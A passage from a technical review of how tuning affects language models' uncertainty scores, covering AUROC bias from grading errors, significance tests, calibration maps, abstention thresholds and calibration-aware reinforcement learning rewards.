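If a grader mislabels 10% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, a score with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74 when the model is right half of the time, since $p$ and $q$ are both 0.9. When the model is right 90% of the time, the measured AUROC is only 0.65, because half of the answers labelled wrong are actually correct, which lowers $q$ to 0.5. A tuned model's score can therefore seem to rank answers less well just because the model became more accurate. A simpler formula by Ielanskyi and colleagues leaves out this effect because it depends only on the grader's error rate. It matches the formula above only when half of the answers are correct.

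Grading errors do more harm when they depend on something that also affects the uncertainty score, such as answer length. Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra" and the model replies "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Rouge-L F1, the usual version of the metric, penalizes extra words and gives this correct reply 0.29, just below the common threshold of 0.3, while "Canberra" alone would get 1. The longer reply also has a lower sequence probability, so the uncertainty score seems to have detected an error, when the reply's length caused both the low grade and the high uncertainty.

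Santilli and colleagues tested how much the choice of grading rule matters. They applied eight uncertainty scores to four tuned models with about 7 billion parameters: Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral. The models answered questions from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, with one brief sentence per question. The researchers graded the same answers with seven kinds of grading rule. Four people also graded each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5.

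The table compares some of these rules. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between graders, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The human graders had kappas of 0.83 to 0.86 with one another.

| Grading rule | Kappa with human graders | Correlation of "correct" labels with answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Rouge-L F1, threshold 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 | −0.7 |
| Rouge-L F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 | −0.6 |
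| Rouge-L F1, threshold 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Rouge-L recall, threshold 1 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore, a model trained to compare texts | 0.82–0.87 | −0.1 |
| Language model as judge | 0.80–0.85 | 0.0 |

The grading rule changed which uncertainty score appeared best. Sequence probability had a correlation of −0.9 with answer length. Its correlation with correctness was 0.7 under Rouge-L F1, a word-overlap metric, at a threshold of 0.1, but only 0.1 under the language-model judge. Answer length alone was competitive with the uncertainty scores under word-overlap grading but came last under the judge.

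The same bias can distort a comparison between any two models that write differently, although Santilli and colleagues did not test base models. *The Illusion of Progress* gives an example from NQ-Open using perplexity, which ranks answers in the same order as length-normalized log-likelihood. With Rouge-L labels, AUROC was 0.852 for a tuned Mistral 7B and 0.709 for Llama 3.1 8B. With labels from a language-model judge, it was 0.584 for Mistral and 0.700 for Llama, so the order reversed.

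The fuzzy match that Tomani and colleagues used may instead favor longer replies, which have more chances to contain the reference answer. Raw likelihood scores long replies as uncertain, so this bias would lower its AUROC. If the base model's answers varied more in length than the tuned model's, the bias could explain part of the rise in likelihood's AUROC after tuning.

Santilli and colleagues recommend using a language-model judge to grade answers, provided researchers have checked it against human graders. They warn against using the same model for both the grading and the uncertainty score, because its errors could affect both. Judges also add noise. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that relying on a single judge can give AUROC a standard deviation of up to 0.04. Averaging results from four judges roughly halves it, and using more than about ten brings little further improvement.

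### Testing whether the difference is real

With $n_+$ correct answers, $n_-$ wrong ones and an AUROC of $A$, Hanley and McNeil's approximate standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_+ - 1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A} - A^2\right) + (n_- - 1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A} - A^2\right)}{n_+ \, n_-}}$$

*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared this formula with DeLong's method, which uses the individual scores, on 40 drug-discovery test sets. The two agreed closely and differed most on the sets with the fewest positive cases.

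Suppose a base model and its tuned version each answer 100 of 200 questions correctly, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70. The standard errors are 0.031 and 0.037. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{0.031^2 + 0.037^2} = 0.048$$

The 95% interval for the drop of 0.10 would run from about 0.005 to 0.195, barely excluding zero. If the tuned model answered 180 questions correctly, its 20 errors would give a standard error of 0.054, and the interval would include zero. The 200-question Nemotron comparison was too small for the same reason.

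Both models answer the same questions, so their estimates are usually positively correlated, and a paired test can account for this. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard error of the difference in the first case falls to 0.034 and the interval narrows to between 0.03 and 0.17.

Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) describe two such tests in *pROC*, their software package for ROC analysis. The paired bootstrap draws a new sample of cases with replacement, recalculates both AUROCs and records their difference. It repeats this 2,000 times and uses the standard deviation of the differences as the standard error. DeLong's test calculates the standard error without resampling and is faster.

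These paired tests take two sets of scores but only one set of labels, so they suit experiments in which both models score the same answers. If each model writes its own answers, one can be right and the other wrong on the same question. Researchers then have to resample whole questions, keeping both models' scores and labels for each question together. Multiple answers to a question should also stay together, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with different phrasings of a question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends both paired comparisons and standard errors that account for related questions.

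*On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains that DeLong's test treats both models as fixed. A bootstrap over questions does the same. A significant difference therefore applies only to the base model and tuned version that were tested. To show that a training method usually produces such a difference, researchers would need to repeat the training or test many pairs of models.

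Small changes in AUROC can be detected reliably only with very large tests. In *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated how many cases a paired test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference from an AUROC of 0.80. Detecting a difference of 0.10 requires 36 to 142 cases in each group (here, correct and wrong answers), depending on the type of score and how strongly the two scores correlate. Detecting a difference of 0.02 requires 909 to 3,709. The small changes that Tomani and colleagues reported for their two entropy scores would therefore be hard to confirm.

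### Fairer designs

When the base and tuned models score the same graded answers, both are tested on the same errors. Ashukha and colleagues accept AUROC comparisons between models when every model is evaluated on the same items with the same labels. Srey and colleagues met this condition by using true and false statements. Researchers can also meet it with model-written answers by having each model answer every question and then having both models score both sets of answers.

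AUROC can drop after tuning because the scores got worse or because the errors became harder to detect. Having each model score both models' answers can separate these explanations. If the tuned model's scores work as well as the base model's on each set of answers, but both models' scores work worse on the tuned model's answers than on the base model's, then tuning has made the errors harder to detect without making the scores worse.

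Scoring the same answers with the models from before and after RLHF can distort the comparison. A model may give another model's answer a low probability because the wording is unfamiliar, and tuned models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own. Semantic entropy is also unsuitable here because it measures how much a model's own answers vary, regardless of which answer is being tested. Researchers can instead measure how many of each model's samples agree with the given answer.

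If each model has to be tested on its own answers, researchers can compare questions of similar difficulty. The simplest way is to keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. In the five-question example, this leaves two correct answers, with scores of 0.90 and 0.80, and one wrong answer, with a score of 0.85. AUROC is 0.5 for both models on these three questions, so the earlier drop came entirely from the two corrected answers.

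But this version discards every question on which tuning changed the result. A less drastic alternative is to group questions by how often other models answer them correctly, calculate AUROC within each group, and average the results with the same weights for both models. In the pooling example, this would have given an AUROC of 0.5 both before and after tuning. Each group needs enough wrong answers for a reasonably precise estimate.

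Reporting AUROC together with accuracy and calibration makes a misleading result easier to spot in any study design. In the five-question example, AUROC alone suggests damage, but accuracy doubled and the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank.

### Which measure should lead

Kuhn and colleagues prefer AUROC to calibration measures for free-form answers. A language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, but calibration requires the probability that an answer's meaning is correct. Computing that exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every way to express the meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues estimated such probabilities by sampling, which weakens this objection, but sampling doesn't help with scores that aren't probabilities, such as semantic entropy.

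In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (September 2026), Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark to report calibration next to its main result. They argue that people and automated systems act on the confidence score they see, so an inflated score does harm even if the scores rank answers well. They consider AUROC harder to interpret and "less useful for deployment". They point out that most benchmarks already grade answers, so researchers only need to add a confidence score. They concede that it is still unclear how to define confidence and correctness for open-ended text.

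Part of their case actually supports measuring discrimination. They compare two models that are both right 90% of the time and prefer the one whose confidence is lower on its wrong answers. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this, since a model that gave every answer 90% confidence would also be perfectly calibrated. Eusebi and colleagues lead with the risk-coverage area for this reason.

Calibration should take priority over AUROC if a person or program will read "90%" as a nine-in-ten chance of being right. AUROC is more relevant for testing whether a score still separates right answers from wrong ones after tuning, provided the comparison accounts for changes in the model's errors.

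### What outsiders cannot test

If a developer releases only a tuned model and gives users only its text, outsiders can still test scores computed from text alone, such as stated confidence and agreement between samples. They can check whether these scores detect the tuned model's errors, but without the base model they cannot determine whether the scores worked better or worse before tuning.

Without access to token probabilities, outsiders cannot calculate the scores based on them. They can estimate the probability of "True" by asking the same question many times, but a few dozen samples will rarely distinguish 0.99 from 0.999. If the sampled answers always agree, outsiders can't tell whether the hidden probabilities are still lower for wrong answers. If the developer's interface adds a template or instructions, they can't separate the effect of those from the effect of training. Open models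 can suggest what tuning does in general, but a closed model may have been trained differently.

Developers have the model from before and after tuning, and all the probabilities, but they publish little about calibration or how tuning changes it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3. All nine report results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reports calibration. Among earlier releases, they name one exception, OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, which compares calibration before and after tuning. They describe their review as an illustration that may have missed isolated cases. It covers models released up to about May 2026, and they looked for calibration, not AUROC.

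## Setting thresholds and repairing calibration

Users who have only the tuned model can still grade a sample of its answers. If the model's scores rank those answers well but run too high, users can use the graded sample to set a threshold and convert the scores into usable probabilities.

### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and a withheld one earns nothing. Giving an answer that is correct with probability $p$ then earns, on average,

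$$p - c(1 - p)$$

which is positive when $p > c/(1+c)$. With calibrated scores, the threshold is therefore 1/2 for a penalty of 1 and 2/3 for a penalty of 2, and nobody has to grade anything. If tuning has pushed nearly every score above 0.9, both thresholds let through almost all the wrong answers.

Plaut and colleagues applied this scoring rule to their 14 chat models. For each model, they chose the probability threshold that earned the most points on 20 randomly selected graded questions, then used it on the remaining questions. The table gives points per 100 questions for six of the models.

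| Model | Penalty 1, all answers | Penalty 1, with threshold | Penalty 2, all answers | Penalty 2, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.3 | 73.6 | 60.0 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.8 | 56.8 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.5 | 38.8 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.1 | 23.5 | −24.3 | 10.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.7 | 17.0 | −29.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | −19.0 | −6.4 | −78.5 | −6.6 |

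None of the 14 models did worse with a threshold than without one. This is an easy test for the weaker models, which could score 0 by withholding every answer. With a penalty of 2, five models stayed below 0 even with the threshold. The other nine scored higher than they would have by answering everything or by answering nothing.

Twenty graded questions worked almost as well as half the dataset, while ten worked much worse. But twenty are too few to estimate precisely how accurate the accepted answers will be. If a threshold accepts 15 of the 20 answers and 12 of those are correct, the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 55% to 93%. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% takes at least 59 accepted answers that are all correct and were not used to choose the threshold.

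### Withholding a fixed share of answers

A user can also set the threshold to withhold a share of answers chosen in advance. This requires uncertainty scores but no graded answers, although the user then doesn't know how accurate the remaining answers are.

Tomani and colleagues tested withholding uncertain answers from the RLHF-tuned Llama 2 on TriviaQA, using semantic entropy to measure uncertainty. Withholding the most uncertain 5% raised accuracy on the rest from 84.4% to 86.0%, and withholding 25% raised it to 92.6%. Out of every 100 answers, the 25 withheld included about 10 of the 16 wrong answers, along with 15 correct ones. Withholding 25 at random would have removed about four wrong answers.

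For unanswerable questions, the score was the number of hedge words instead. A threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of answerable questions caught nearly 50% of unanswerable ones.

They also tried to filter out unsafe replies to prompts designed to elicit harmful content. Withholding the 10% of replies with the lowest likelihood raised the share of safe replies from 92.1% to 95.1% on one set of prompts and from 92.5% to 99.4% on another. Tuned models often refuse in stock phrases, which have a high probability, so the score may mainly separate standard refusals from other replies and may have little to do with doubt.

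In Liu's test on 500 grade-school maths problems, withholding the half of the answers with the highest token entropy raised the tuned Qwen3 14B's accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%, but withholding the longest solutions instead raised it to 96.0%. Graded answers are therefore also useful for checking whether a model's probabilities detect wrong answers better than a simple measure such as length.

### Turning scores into probabilities

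Graded answers can also show what a score is worth as a probability. **Platt scaling** fits an S-shaped curve to them:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(a s + b)$$

Here $s$ is the confidence score, often expressed as log-odds, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The parameters $a$ and $b$ minimize the cross-entropy loss on the graded answers. In the earlier example, the model gives its answers a confidence of 0.98 on easy questions and 0.92 on hard ones, but it gets 80% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones right. With $a = 1.24$ and $b = -3.42$, the curve maps 0.98 to 0.80 and 0.92 to 0.40.

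**Isotonic regression** fits a map from scores to probabilities that never decreases, without assuming a particular curve. It sorts the graded answers by score and, wherever accuracy falls as the score rises, merges neighbouring answers and assigns each one the group's average accuracy. The result has the smallest squared error on the graded answers of any map that never decreases. In the earlier five-answer example, the tuned model's scores were 0.90 (wrong), 0.95 (correct), 0.96 (wrong), 0.97 (correct) and 0.99 (correct). Isotonic regression turns them into 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

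Isotonic regression can map a score of 0.97 to a probability of 1 based on only two answers. It therefore needs many more graded answers than Platt scaling, which estimates only two numbers.

Platt scaling with a positive $a$ is strictly increasing, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. If the score ranks answers backwards, the fitted $a$ is negative and the curve reverses the order. Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly by creating ties. In the example, the one pair in the wrong order (0.95 and 0.96) becomes a tie, which raises AUROC from 0.83 to 0.92 on those five answers. But on new answers, merging can also tie pairs that were in the right order. No increasing map can move a correct answer from below a wrong one to above it.

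Liu applied Platt scaling to the token entropy of the tuned Qwen3 14B on the 790 TruthfulQA questions, always testing the curve on questions not used to fit it. ECE fell from 0.182 to 0.021, but the Brier score fell only from 0.285 to 0.247. Since 54.6% of the answers were correct, giving every answer a confidence of 0.546 would produce a Brier score of 0.248. The rescaled scores were therefore hardly more informative than a constant, which is consistent with their AUROC of 0.599.

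### When the questions change

The accuracy of a fitted map depends on how closely the new questions match the graded ones used to fit it. Suppose the model in the Platt scaling example moves to a harder subject. Its confidence is still 0.98 on easier questions and 0.92 on harder ones, but it now gets only 50% and 10% of them right, respectively. The old map still gives probabilities of 0.80 and 0.40, so both are 30 points too high. The confidence scores still rank right answers above wrong ones at least as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.71.

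If users ask about several subjects, a single calibration map may be right on average but wrong for each subject, as in the earlier history and chemistry example. Fitting a separate map for each subject can correct this. It can also improve the ranking of answers across all subjects, because the resulting probability depends on the subject as well as the score.

In some subjects, the score may even tend to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Liu divided the TruthfulQA categories into 12 in which token entropy detected errors (AUROC 0.658) and 12 in which it ranked answers backwards (AUROC 0.395). The true split is probably less sharp, because each category had only about 14 graded questions and some would fall below 0.5 by chance. Liu did not test whether a curve fitted on one dataset works on another.

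### The cost of compressed scores

Thresholds are also harder to use when tuning has squeezed most scores into a narrow range. Xie and colleagues showed this with a system that answers TriviaQA questions. The model first answers from memory. If its confidence is below the threshold, the system retrieves documents, the model answers again, and the system keeps whichever answer has the higher confidence.

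The comparison is between the tuned Qwen3 4B, whose scores reinforcement learning had sharpened, and a version of it trained further by supervised fine-tuning. Gains are percentage points of accuracy above a baseline that never retrieves.

| Threshold | Questions with retrieval, sharpened | Gain, sharpened | Questions with retrieval, fine-tuned | Gain, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.0% | 9.1 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
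| 0.7 | 29.0% | 10.2 | 57.6% | 18.8 |
| 0.9 | 30.6% | 10.6 | 83.5% | 19.7 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 17.8 | 100% | 19.8 |

Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 hardly affected the sharpened model. It got only 60% of the gain available from retrieval because more than half of its answers had confidence close to 1. Retrieving documents for half the questions would require a threshold above 0.999.

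This problem is partly avoidable. The sharpened scores still had an AUROC of 0.829, so the system could retrieve documents for the least confident half of questions instead of using a fixed threshold. This works until it reaches answers tied at exactly 1, which the scores can't rank.

Xie and colleagues also credit better calibration for the fine-tuned model's higher gain per retrieval when each model retrieved for about a fifth of the questions. Calibration alone can't explain this, because rescaling confidence with an increasing function doesn't change which fifth of the questions has the lowest confidence. Fine-tuning also raised AUROC to 0.908, so the model more often retrieved for questions it would otherwise get wrong. Calibration could matter in the last step, where the system compares an answer from memory with one based on documents. If documents raise confidence more than accuracy,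 the system will sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also change the training itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $y = 1$ for a correct answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

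$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

The first term is the usual reward for correctness, and the second subtracts the answer's Brier score. A correct answer with a confidence of 1 scores 1, a wrong answer with the same confidence scores -1, and any answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0.

If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the average reward simplifies to

$$p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the answer's true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. Both terms are needed. With the Brier term alone, a model could get the maximum reward by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

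Replacing the Brier score with cross-entropy could give a deliberately wrong answer a higher reward than an honest attempt. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, even with a stated confidence of 50%, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions were hard or impossible to answer from the text. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

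| Confidence score | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
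| RLCR, stated | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved stated confidence on both measures, with almost no loss of accuracy (62.1% on HotpotQA, against 63.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning). Most of the gain came from the reward. Merely prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

On HotpotQA, the answer probabilities of the model trained the ordinary way were best at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Damani and colleagues say that this score performs poorly, which on HotpotQA is true only of its calibration. A map fitted to graded answers might have repaired that calibration without retraining. RLCR has a clearer advantage on the other datasets, where its AUROC held up while that of the answer probabilities fell to 0.60.

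The separate classifier is a second language model trained to predict whether the first one's answers are correct. Its ECE rose from 0.07 on HotpotQA to 0.24 on the other datasets, so it had much the same weakness as a fitted map. RLCR's ECE also rose, from 0.03 to 0.21. On new kinds of question, the RLCR model sometimes stated high confidence in several contradictory answers.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models on maths. RLCR and the classifier both had an ECE of 0.10 on maths, but the classifier ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR. A short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR closed that gap but lowered accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, against 52.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

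### When the two measures diverge

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train a model to state its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The first estimate should predict how often the model would solve the problem, so the reward compares it with the share of correct answers among several attempts. The second should predict whether the answer just given is correct, so the reward depends only on that answer's grade. Both rewards use squared error, and a separate reward for correct answers discourages deliberate mistakes.

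The researchers trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on maths problems and compared CALIBER with RLCR and simplified versions of other methods. In CoCA-lite, the model states its confidence only before reasoning. In DCPO-lite, it does so only afterwards, and the target is halfway between the two that CALIBER uses. The table shows results on 1,000 maths problems, using CALIBER's second confidence score.

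| Method | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| DCPO-lite | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| CoCA-lite | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

For the smaller model, CALIBER was best on both measures. For the larger one, it had the lowest ECE, but RLCR and DCPO-lite had slightly higher AUROCs. With about 180 wrong answers, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.015, so these three methods are too close to rank by AUROC.

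Calibration and ranking diverge much more for CoCA-lite. Its ECE on the 30B model is almost as low as CALIBER's, yet its scores rank answers no better than chance. It answered 82.8% of the problems correctly. A constant confidence of 0.828 would have a Brier score of 0.142, and CoCA-lite's was 0.143, so it had apparently learned to state its average accuracy every time.

Finlay and colleagues chose which version of each model to report by its results on these 1,000 problems, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic. On the other datasets, which they did not use for this choice, CALIBER's 30B model had an ECE of 0.025 on graduate-level science questions, 0.111 on TriviaQA and 0.399 on SimpleQA, where it answered only 5% of questions correctly. Its AUROC on SimpleQA was still 0.673. A user could therefore find some of the errors by ranking the answers, but the stated probabilities would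 be badly misleading.

### What models learn about their own errors

Training a model to predict its own accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will detect errors it makes consistently. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model had to predict the probability it would give to the correct option. The researchers tested the models on topics left out of the training.

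Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy ($r = 0.04$). After training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy averaged 0.73. The researchers then asked whether the predictions followed accuracy itself or merely consistency, which they define as

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it favours, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't.

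Whether Qwen3.5 9B's predictions tracked accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the subject. On arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics, its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medicine, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.94. The model predicted high accuracy on many medical questions where it almost always chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower on many questions.

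A correlation of 0.81 is still strong, because a competent model's consistent answers are usually right. So the predictions would detect many errors on questions where the model's answers vary. But they would miss many of the repeated errors that semantic entropy also misses, even though this model had trained on tens of thousands of other medical questions.

The order in which the models learned the two patterns suggests why. They learned to follow consistency early in training, and this carried over to other datasets. They learned to follow accuracy later, and this worked only on questions similar to the training data. Developers may therefore need graded examples on topics close to those people will use a model for, to catch errors that it repeats with confidence.
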